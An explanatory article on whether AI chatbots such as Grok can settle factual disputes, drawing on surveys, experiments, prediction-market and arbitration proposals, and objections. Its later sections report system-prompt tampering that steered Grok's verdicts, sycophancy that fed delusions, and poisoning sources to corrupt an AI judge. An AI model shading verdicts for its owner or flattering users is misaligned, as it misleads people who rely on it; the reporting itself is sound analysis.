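# Whether AI systems could serve as trusted arbiters of truth, and how gaps in training data would erode that trust

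## What it means for an AI system to settle a factual dispute

An arbiter of truth is a person or thing whose verdict on a disputed fact all sides accept, including the side that loses. A jury does this for the facts of a criminal trial, and an almanac can do it for a bet about the height of a mountain. In the past few years, people have begun to ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to settle factual disputes. Each runs on a large language model, which learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text (its training data) and uses them to produce new text. A chatbot's verdict is its answer that a claim is true, false, mixed or undecidable.

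Much of the settling of factual disputes by AI happens in public on X, formerly Twitter, where any user can tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, beneath someone else's post and get a reply that the whole thread can read. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues observed more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. They also sorted 41,735 exchanges by the role Grok played, and one of those roles is "Truth Arbiter", in which Grok decides a question that several users contest. The label is a little generous, because Grok issues decisions but an arbiter in the full sense also needs disputants who accept them.

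### One argument over a viral post

The Indian news outlet The Quint describes a case in which a woman posted an argument about Tamil Nadu and other Indian states. She backed it with the 2024 Annual Status of Education Report, which assesses schooling and learning among children in rural India. Some users supported her and others questioned her. One user tagged Grok, which seemed to endorse the post, replying "no agenda, just numbers talking". She answered her critics with a screenshot of that exchange. Another user then asked Perplexity, a rival AI system.

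In the dispute between the woman and one of her doubters, whether Grok's verdict was accurate depends on what the education report found, regardless of anyone's opinion of Grok. The Quint deliberately left the claim unchecked. People trusted the verdict if they were ready to rely on it, and the poster was ready to rely on it, or at least to use it.

It is harder to say whether her trust in Grok was warranted. Trust is warranted when it depends on how accurate the system is on the question at hand. If she believed Grok because its answer matched her view, her trust was unwarranted even if the answer was right, since she would have believed it just as firmly on a subject where Grok is unreliable.

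An arbiter also needs the authority to end the dispute, which Grok lacked here, because the argument moved on to Perplexity. X could create the appearance of authority by hiding every post that Grok labels false. That would remove the argument from view, but the loser would still think she was right. People might call Grok a censor or a referee, but it would not be an arbiter that both sides accept.

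A conversational manner can raise people's trust in an AI system even when its answers are false. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people each sent one question to what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got a more conversational version found it more credible, even when its answers were absurd. Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button they had to click to check the answer, or an optional version of that button. Trust fell only among those who clicked to check, and nearly half did so when they had the choice. The test was narrow, since each person asked only one question and the study used a single invented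 health assistant.

People who ask an AI system for a verdict have also not necessarily agreed to accept it. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 47,899 verification requests that users sent to Grok in January and February 2026, and classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person they are replying to. The exact share is uncertain. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classed 9.9% of a broader set of Grok prompts as humour, which is a different category. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026), a poll of 1,000 U.S. adults, found that about 8% use chatbots to gather information to win an argument, which does not commit them to accepting an answer that goes against them.

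### How an AI system reaches a verdict

The system first has to work out what the claim is. A user may ask "Is this true?" about a post that contains several assertions, a picture and a joke. In Wack and Warren's data, 89.8% of the answered requests concerned the truth of a statement, about 5% the authenticity of an image or video, and 4.6% whether a quotation was genuine. Even a plain statement can have two readings. In the education dispute, one claim is that the figures appear in the report, and a broader one is that they prove the woman's point. Grok's remark about numbers fits the first claim, but her critics may well have been disputing the second.

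Next the system may look for evidence by searching the web or a document store before it answers, which is called retrieval. *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a talk in which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that chatbots are no longer just next-word predictors, because they now combine a language model with tools that search the web, fetch documents and write code to analyse data. The results of retrieval vary a lot. For the education post, they might be the report itself, a newspaper's summary of it, or other people's posts about the summary.

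The model then composes an answer from the request and the search results. Training shapes every part of how it weighs them, including which passages it treats as relevant, which sources it treats as reliable, and how plausible it rated the claim before the search. If the search finds nothing useful, the model can rely only on patterns learned in training.

Training data coverage matters most at this stage, though it also matters at the earlier ones. Coverage means how much training material there is on a given group, place, language or subject, and how varied it is. A coverage gap is any of these on which the training data are thin. A model with little training text in some language may misread the post before it looks anything up, then search in English and miss the one document that answers the question. Such cases are not rare. Mei and colleagues found that only 51% of the posts calling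 on Grok were in English, and Bobek and colleagues cite earlier research in which the accuracy of language models at fact-checking varied between languages. Retrieval can fill a gap in training when good documents exist online, but models also learn from the web, so the subjects with thin training data often have few good pages to find.

Last, the system gives a verdict or abstains, meaning it declines to give one because the evidence or its knowledge is too weak. Abstaining is the sensible response to a coverage gap, but a system can do it at the right moments only if it has good calibration, a match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Grok rarely abstains. Of the 24,439 posts in Wack and Warren's sample for which they had an answer, Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and abstained on 2.1%. Nobody knows how many of those posts were undecidable at the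 time, so the 2.1% rate is not necessarily an error, but it looks low for a stream of viral posts.

The wording of the answer also matters. For their trust to be warranted, readers need something they can check, but only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. Some verdicts were also unclear. When two research coders sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed or declined, they agreed on 84%. They almost never differed when both saw a plain true or false, so the disagreements were mainly over hedged replies. Two disputants with something at stake will presumably agree less often than the coders did, and each can read a hedged reply as taking their side.

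### Four kinds of dispute

How much this matters depends on the question. To score a system, researchers need ground truth, the answer they treat as correct, which is much easier to establish for some disputes than for others.

Disputes about settled facts, such as whether ginger outperforms chemotherapy or who is standing for a given office, are easy for an AI system to resolve. Many independent sources record the answer, the training data cover it well, and anyone who loses the dispute and doubts the chatbot can check elsewhere.

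Breaking news is hard for an AI system to check because the event happened after the model's training ended. The system has to rely on retrieval, and in the first hours a search may return little besides the rumour itself. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok and Perplexity both confirmed the claim when users asked about it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that had drawn over 6.8 million views. In some replies, Grok said the airport was in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Newer models have replaced those versions, but they still cannot retrieve a reliable account that nobody has written yet. The cargo plane claim also shows why checking Grok's answer with Perplexity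 is a weaker test than it seems, since two systems that read the same rumour can make the same mistake. Indicator, a publication that tracks requests to Grok, advises against trusting it for a one-off verdict on fast-moving news, though it allows that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many requests.

Other facts are old and stable, but few sources record them. Bobek and colleagues give the sample prompt "Where does this surname originate from?" Many books answer this for Smith, but the origin of a family name from a small language community may be recorded only in one unscanned register. The model can still produce a fluent answer by analogy with names it knows better. Coverage gaps cause most of their harm in disputes of this kind, partly because few readers can notice the error, and researchers have the same difficulty in establishing ground truth.

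Many questions mix fact with value, including "Who is right?" and "Messi or Ronaldo?", which are also among the sample prompts. In politics, the mixture can be hard for the people involved to notice. A Pew Research Center survey in October 2026 covered people who use chatbots for election information. According to a local news summary, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 71% of them checked the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. An AI system can determine what a candidate voted for, but it has no ground truth for whether the vote was a good one, so the honest course is to answer the factual part and abstain on the rest. The public seems to recognize this difference, since 63% in Verasight's poll were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them pick a candidate.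 The education dispute probably also mixes fact with value, if the two sides disagreed about which state governs its schools better.

### How common the practice is

X users often ask AI systems to check facts. In the latest count, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (*@Grok Is This True?*, 2026, cited in Wack and Warren) found that users asked Grok or Perplexity for a fact-check 1,555,275 times in English alone from February to September 2025. Fact-checking made up 17.8% of the Grok prompts that Bobek and colleagues studied and 21.7% of those in Mei and colleagues' sample. But about three-quarters of the users in Bobek and colleagues' data called on Grok only once, and Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days.

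The claim that 10% of Americans already treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" is wrong. Lichtenberg attributes the figure to a 2026 Pew survey in the report on Narayanan's talk, which forecast that many people will come to treat chatbots this way. For support, Lichtenberg links to Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), an essay by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari. The essay's headline describes one American in ten as reviving the practice of prophecy, but in the text the 10% are people who use chatbots for emotional support or companionship.

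Pew's own page is narrower still. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the wording and results of a survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026. Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice". Twenty per cent of them said yes, which comes to 10% of all adults. Companionship was a separate item, at 4%. So the figure has nothing to do with settling facts. (It is also a fair warning about retrieval: a chatbot that found Lichtenberg's article and looked no further would confirm the error.)

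Other survey questions come closer. In the same February survey, 42% of adults said they use chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) put the share who do so at least sometimes at 15% in August, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never do. In Verasight's March poll, 24% said that when informing themselves about politics, they use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone. Pew's October survey implies a far lower share for the midterm elections, about 6% of adults. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information, and the 6% is 71% of that group.

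None of these surveys asked whether people accept a chatbot's verdict when it goes against them, which is what would make the chatbot an arbiter. There are signs that many would not. Pew found that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of adults who do not use chatbots named distrust of their accuracy as a major reason.

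### Where the positions part

Supporters of AI arbitration hold that AI systems are, or soon will be, accurate enough to settle most factual disputes faster and more cheaply than any human institution. Opponents would deny every AI system this role because they think a good average score does not entitle anyone to make the final decision. Under a middle position, AI systems would gather evidence and propose verdicts, while people would run the procedure and make the final decision.

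Supporters and skeptics of AI arbiters disagree about how accurate AI verdicts are, which quickly leads them to disagree about who supplies the ground truth. They also disagree about whether the remaining errors are scattered or fall on particular groups because of coverage gaps, as many people believe happened when face recognition failed on Black faces. Finally, they disagree about whether people who see such an error will trust the system less on the questions where it is weak, give up on AI systems altogether, or carry on as before. Supporters need the first reaction to be common, because otherwise people will either reject the system even where it is right or keep trusting it where it is wrong.

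## The case for letting AI systems settle factual disputes

Most people who argue about a fact online have nobody to settle it. Professional fact-checkers can check only a small number of claims, and they tend to choose prominent ones. Anyone can ask an AI system about any claim. The case for AI arbitration allows for some errors, as long as the system is better than whatever people would otherwise rely on, which is often another post.

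### Speed, cost and reach

On X, users can ask Grok about a post while other users write corrections to it through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system, so the two can be compared directly. Wack and Warren followed 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. At least seven months later, 84.4% had no note at all and only 3.3% displayed one. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, whose median reply took 59 seconds.

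AI fact checks are also cheap. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a fact-checking chatbot for an experiment in which each participant checked eight political headlines. Web searches cost about $0.48 per participant, or six cents a headline, and running the language model cost a negligible amount. The researchers paid each participant $4 for their time, about eight times what the searches cost.

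A chatbot will also explain its verdict, produce evidence and answer as many follow-up questions as the reader has, whereas a reader who doubts a fact-checker's label has to look elsewhere. The philosopher Dan Williams compares this to the journalist Walter Lippmann's old proposal for "intelligence bureaus" that would assemble facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and policymakers. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams thinks Silicon Valley has accidentally built something like them in commercial chatbots. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines citizens using AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise.

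Supporters also argue that AI systems could reach people whom the press no longer reaches. Arvind Narayanan said in his "truth oracle" talk that the X users who settle arguments through Grok are mostly conservatives with little trust in legacy media. Renault and colleagues likewise found that the people asking Grok for fact-checks skewed Republican, but that Perplexity's users skewed Democratic. If each side has its own preferred AI system, a verdict from either one may reach only the people already inclined to accept it.

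### Confirming claims that are true

Grok also confirms claims that people doubt, which other fact-checking systems rarely do. Of the 19,042 posts on which it gave a plain true or false verdict, it rated 51.4% true. If those verdicts are roughly right, someone who asks "is this true?" is about as likely to be doubting an accurate post as a false one.

Professional fact-checkers rarely publish verdicts confirming a claim. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts in a database covering 39 organisations were "true". For Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, the share was 73.7%. This suggests that the low share elsewhere is due in large part to how organisations select claims, though the comparison cannot prove it.

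Community Notes cannot display a note confirming that a post is accurate, however highly people rate it. Contributors who write a note must classify the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and other contributors then rate the note. Wack and Warren examined the public scoring code and found that both rules for displaying a note apply only to notes that call the post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in the sample. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than the critical ones (60.6% against 50.0%), but X displayed none of them.

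X stopped assigning statuses to notes confirming a post in March 2022 because raters often said that the post did not need a note. It later resumed rating these notes but has never let them qualify for display, although its documentation says it plans to.

The omission probably does some harm. Pfänder and Altay (2025), whom Wack and Warren cite, reviewed 67 experimental articles and found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Hoes and colleagues (2024), also cited there, found that fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduce belief in true claims as well as false ones. A system that confirms the claim it is asked about half the time could counteract this.

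But the 51.4% figure is only as reliable as Grok's verdicts. In a sample of cases Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This shows that Grok was not simply agreeing with everything, but two AI systems can share a mistake, as they did over the Chinese cargo planes. Agreement with professional fact-checkers is a better test, and in Renault and colleagues' data, Grok agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Wack and Warren did not observe whether the people who asked Grok believed its answers.

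### Narayanan's forecast of a "truth oracle"

Narayanan expects the habit to spread well beyond X. In the October 2026 talk that Lichtenberg reported, he estimated that in about a decade many people could treat chatbots as a "truth oracle". He said that "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for political office, are moving to chatbots, while contested questions, narrative and storytelling would stay with journalists.

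Part of his reasoning is technical. Errors that were common a year earlier have become rare now that chatbots have search and coding tools. His examples were miscounting the letters in "strawberry" and Google's AI advising people to put glue on pizza. He described the remaining problems as "gradually getting solved".

The case also rests on the precedent of Wikipedia, which people were once told to distrust but later came to see as much more authoritative. Narayanan thinks that public expectations of chatbots will catch up with their performance in the same way, and that his elementary-school-age children may never experience hallucinations (confident false statements by a chatbot) as today's adults do.

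Wikipedia is a weaker precedent for trusting chatbots than it seems. It publishes its sources and the full history of every article, and a reader who spots a mistake can fix it for later readers. A chatbot composes a new answer for each user, so when one user corrects an error, the correction usually doesn't reach anyone else. People may come to trust chatbots simply because they stop noticing errors, especially on subjects with thin training data.

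Narayanan said he was not calling the change inevitable or good, and he warned the audience that he might not know what he was talking about because he had never worked in a newsroom. According to *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), he also wants journalists to have a "seat at the table" when AI companies shape their algorithms, along the lines of Meta's Oversight Board. His remarks support the claim that people will treat chatbots as arbiters, but he does not argue that they should.

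### The argument that chatbots moderate opinion

Several writers in 2026 went further than Narayanan and argued that the spread of chatbots would be good for public debate. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes between technologies that make people's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge in sixteenth-century Europe, and social media does so now. American network television made them converge. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts.

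Matthews groups chatbots with television. His example is an argument on X after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. The investor Paul Graham commented on the killing, and people on the tech right attacked him for it. Some people replying to him asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, and told another user that the agent was not justified in using lethal force. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

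The second question is partly legal and moral, so it is less a matter of fact than the first. But the example shows Grok giving unwelcome answers to its owner's political allies. Matthews's explanation is that companies train these models on very similar, enormous collections of text, and that a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user supplies some context. Social media companies, by contrast, choose a different feed for each person.

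If AI systems agree because they learned from the same text, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right, which weakens the case for letting them settle disputes. They will also tend to have the same coverage gaps, so a person wronged by one system's error may get the same error from the next.

Dan Williams argues that commercial incentives push AI companies towards accuracy. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling chatbots a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts after social media had moved it towards the public. AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence, and a product that spreads partisan falsehoods is hard to sell as expert. It also exposes the company to lawsuits and embarrassment. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) adds that the most important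 customers are businesses, and that lawyers, bankers and consultants have little use for a model that gets facts wrong.

The commercial incentive to make AI systems accurate is real but uneven. A bank will pay for accuracy about company accounts, and a law firm for accuracy about case law. Neither has much reason to pay for accuracy about the history of a village in Tamil Nadu, so commercial pressure may improve accuracy least where training data are already sparse.

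In March 2026 the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and political beliefs to examine how popular chatbots shape conversations with people who hold such views. On average, Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All of them pushed hardliners on both sides away from the extremes. This held even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics, and after he allowed for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which people who post on social media endorse more often than the general population does.

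UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Kotran, who admires it, describes it as a simulation. Its results show which way chatbots push users, but real users might not change their views.

Moderate views are also not always accurate. Matthews concedes that the shared reality television created was slanted. In 1961, for example, the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation. A chatbot in Burn-Murdoch's test could likewise move a hardliner towards the centre on a question where the centre is wrong. And since Grok and its rivals push users towards different centres, the convergence seems stronger on factual matters, such as vaccines and autism, than on policy. This supports the case for AI arbiters of fact reasonably well, but it is a narrower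 result than the column's headline suggests.

Matthews's main doubt is about sycophancy. After long conversations, some chatbots have supported users' outright delusions, which is the opposite of building a shared reality. He thinks this happens to a minority of users and that the threat of large legal payouts is pushing companies to fix it, but he says he does not know.

### Whether AI corrections change beliefs

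There is better evidence that people change their minds after talking to an AI system. In the best-known early study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss conspiracy theories with a language model and found that the conversations reduced their belief in the theories. The study showed that people whom many had thought unreachable would respond to a chatbot's arguments, but it did not establish how well chatbots work as fact-checkers. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks from ChatGPT did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, partly because ChatGPT at the time labelled only 15% of true headlines as true.

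In July 2026, He and colleagues published experiments using a much stronger system, GPT-5.1 with live web search, to test whether its political leaning mattered. They made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. Each was instructed to reflect its side's principles and could search only fact-checking sites and its own side's news outlets. Every answer had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite at least three sources, including a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

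The researchers recruited 705 American adults. Each participant first rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used one chatbot for four headlines and the opposite one for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose a chatbot and kept it. The average changes in trust that He and colleagues measured, in points on the scale, were as follows:

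| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Supporters can point out that correct verdicts moved people's ratings by most of a point or more, and that the chatbot's politics barely mattered. The one clear exception came in the first study. When a true headline was politically unwelcome to a participant, a correct verdict raised trust less if the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant. For false headlines, perceived distance made no difference. This is fairly strong evidence that an AI system can correct people across party lines, but participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation,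 so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People followed the verdict and had little ability to tell a good one from a bad one, though they resisted somewhat more when the chatbot called a false headline true. A verdict of "unverifiable" also lowered trust in three of the four comparisons. So even when a coverage gap makes abstaining the right response, many readers would apparently take it as a reason to doubt the claim.

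The benefit depends on the chatbot usually being right, and in this experiment it was. The left-leaning version labelled 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning version 80% to 91%, depending on the study and on whether the headline was true. But He and colleagues took their false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to consult such sites, so in many cases a human had already published the answer. The experiment shows that a chatbot can deliver a fact-checker's verdict persuasively and cheaply. It is weaker evidence about disputes that no fact-checker has examined, which make up most of those people bring to Grok.

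When participants in the second study were free to choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Their choice did little harm because both chatbots were mostly accurate. It would matter more if someone built a persuasive chatbot to mislead people. A 2026 study by Costello and colleagues found that language models can raise belief in conspiracies as effectively as they lower it.

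### AI judges for prediction markets

Formal proposals for AI arbitration try to secure both sides' consent before anyone knows the verdict, a step missing from arguments on X.

One such proposal concerns prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Somebody has to decide whether it did. In January 2026 the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argued in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that settling that question is one of the biggest obstacles to the markets' growth. In one case, people bet more than $200 million on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit to an event. The BBC and other outlets described what he wore as a suit, and the market first resolved to "yes". Then the holders of a crypto token called UMA, who vote on disputed contracts, changed the result to "no". Hall objects that large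 token holders can vote on contracts they have bet on.

Under Hall's design, whoever creates a contract would write down the criteria for resolving it, the exact version of the language model that will judge it, the exact prompt, and the information sources the model may use. These terms would go onto a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can quietly alter. Traders could read them before betting and stay out if they disliked them. When the contract was due to be resolved, the model would run with that prompt, and its output would decide who got paid.

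Hall argues that such a judge would be harder to corrupt than a committee, because a model owns no tokens and can't be bribed. An attacker would have to plant false stories in the sources it uses, or poison its training data long in advance. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but thinks traders can allow for them if its behavior is predictable and they know which model they are betting on.

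That may be good enough for traders, but it is an odd standard for an arbiter of truth. Suppose traders know that a model tends to give more weight to government statements than to opposition reports. The price of a contract like the one on Venezuela's disputed presidential election would then partly reflect that tendency, making it a worse guide to who had won. Hall makes the same complaint about the current system, in which prices reflect both the chance of an event and guesses about how the people in charge will rule.

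Committing to a model in advance is also hard. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI judges will work only if their decisions are reproducible. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a web search can return different pages an hour later. If a company owns the model, the blockchain can record the model's name, but the company still runs it and can withdraw it.

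Hall's design gives traders no way to appeal a verdict they think is wrong. People would still control the general rules, such as which models to trust and what to do when one gives an obviously wrong answer. Hall proposes trying the design on low-stakes contracts first to build a track record.

The idea also has backers with a stake in it. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. a16z crypto's *What happens when markets become computers?* refers to the firm's investment in Kalshi, a prediction market. a16z would profit if traders came to trust how these markets resolve, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

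### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association has gone further and put a system into use. The association is a nonprofit that runs private proceedings in which parties accept a binding decision instead of going to court. It announced the system's launch on 3 November 2025 in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Dominic Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes it as the first time a major arbitration institution has let parties choose an AI arbitrator.

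Despite its name, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator leaves the final decision to a human. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that both parties must first agree to use the system. They submit their claims and evidence, then check that the system has summarised their submissions accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The association says that the award, and the responsibility for it, belong to the human.

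The association's system handles only two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without witness testimony. The association trained it on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Limiting the system to the kind of case for which it has plenty of training data is a sensible way to deal with coverage gaps. The association plans to extend it to other industries, other types of case and larger claims, and later to cross-border disputes, but its training data may be much thinner in those areas.

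The association reports that early testing of its own tool brought decisions 20% to 25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%. It built the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, according to *AI-Powered Construction Arbitration Launched by the American Arbitration Association* (2025). Law360 reported in *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* that Bridget McCormack, who led the association at the launch, is moving to the AI company Clio as its general manager of judiciary. The people promoting the system have relevant expertise, and some also have a commercial stake in the wider use of AI in legal disputes.

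This arrangement comes the closest of these to a real arbiter, because the losing side has agreed in advance to accept the result and a court will normally enforce it. But the parties consent to a decision by a named human, so it is hard to say how readily they would accept one made by an AI system alone.

A losing party has few ways to object. Courts can set aside an arbitration award, but usually only on narrow grounds, and they do not normally rehear the facts. Heavy reliance on AI may be becoming one of those grounds. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel decision in Canada that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious mistakes. In the association's process, the parties never see the AI system's draft, so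 the losing party cannot tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged.

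## The case against any AI arbiter of truth

The main objections to AI arbiters would apply even to a system that hardly ever got a fact wrong. They arise because people arguing in public, unlike the two companies in a construction arbitration, usually haven't agreed on the rules or on who will run the proceedings. Opponents argue that people disagree about what makes a claim true, that whoever sets up an AI system can change its verdicts, and that rival countries and parties will each build their own.

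### Competing standards of truth

Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a claim true. The correspondence theory requires it to match reality, and the coherence theory requires it to fit into a wider system of beliefs. Consensus theorists say a claim is true if a community would agree on it under ideal conditions, and pragmatists ask whether believing it works in practice. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that an AI system's accuracy score measures only how well its answers match a ground truth that somebody chose beforehand.

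Some critics go further and argue that a language model blends these standards into one confident statement. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022, is a convenient example because OpenAI described how it made the model. The model first learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of web text, which favours whatever people write most often, a crude form of consensus. About 40 contractors then ranked its answers, partly by how helpful they were (a pragmatic standard) and partly by whether they matched what the contractors knew about the world. The model also tends to produce text that coheres with the question and with its earlier text. Users can't tell from an answer which of these standards produced it.

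This matters when the standards disagree. Most English-language text credits Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while many Russians would name Alexander Popov. A helpful answer gives one name, but the historical record contains several candidates, and the choice between them depends on what counts as a radio.

The objection has little force on plain factual questions, though, because philosophers can disagree about why a claim is true and still agree that it is. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made InstructGPT, sometimes completed "two plus two equals" with "five", probably because so many people quote that line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a reasonable completion as a record of what people write, but nobody with a dispute about arithmetic wants such a record, and the answer is four under every serious theory of truth. Theories of truth also agree on who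 is standing for office, or whether an education report contains a certain figure.

Li and colleagues also argue that a language model predicts plausible words and has no real way to check them. This argument was stronger when chatbots answered from memory. A system that searches for the education report and reads the table is checking its answer against an outside source, even if it sometimes misreads the table.

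The harder cases are questions that sound simple but depend on definitions. To answer "Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016?", someone has to decide whether to count deaths or incidents, which attacks were political, and which side each attacker belonged to. An AI system can handle this by saying which definition it used and how the answer would change under another. This verdict is narrower than the disputants asked for, but they might both accept it.

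Li and colleagues also worry about an "accuracy paradox", in which people check a system less as it gets more accurate, so the remaining errors do more damage. They argue that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would be a problem in law or medicine, because users couldn't tell which answers were wrong. This is a good reason for an AI system to show how certain it is. It isn't a reason to prefer a less accurate system, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it is.

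### Who controls the instructions

Most commercial chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company, before the user's message. The company can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model. In 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". New England Public Media (2025) reported that Grok's answer then changed to "low fertility rates", in line with Musk's own view.

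That question is mostly a matter of opinion, but something similar happened when a user asked Grok about political violence in June 2025. Grok answered that the right had been more violent, and Musk replied that he was working on a fix, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to Fix Grok After AI Disagrees With Him*.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a later test in which Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under different system prompts that xAI had used, to see how its answers had changed. Under the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer the violence question without "neutral statistics". By 6 July, xAI had told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and it said the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

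In June, Grok had said that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Both statements could be true, since one is about deaths and the other about incidents. So an owner can reverse a system's apparent verdict on such a question without introducing a false statement, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately might find nothing to correct.

Musk had only partial control over Grok's answers. By 11 July, the updates had moved them to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

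The changes also had effects that xAI said it didn't want. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt.

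Someone other than an AI system's owner can change its verdicts. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company told users someone had got around its review process.

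Three months earlier, Grok 3 had briefly been instructed not to mention Musk or Donald Trump when users asked who spreads misinformation. TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reports that Grok's answer to that question softened around then. xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. If he is right, one employee was able to change what Grok told the public about the company's owner.

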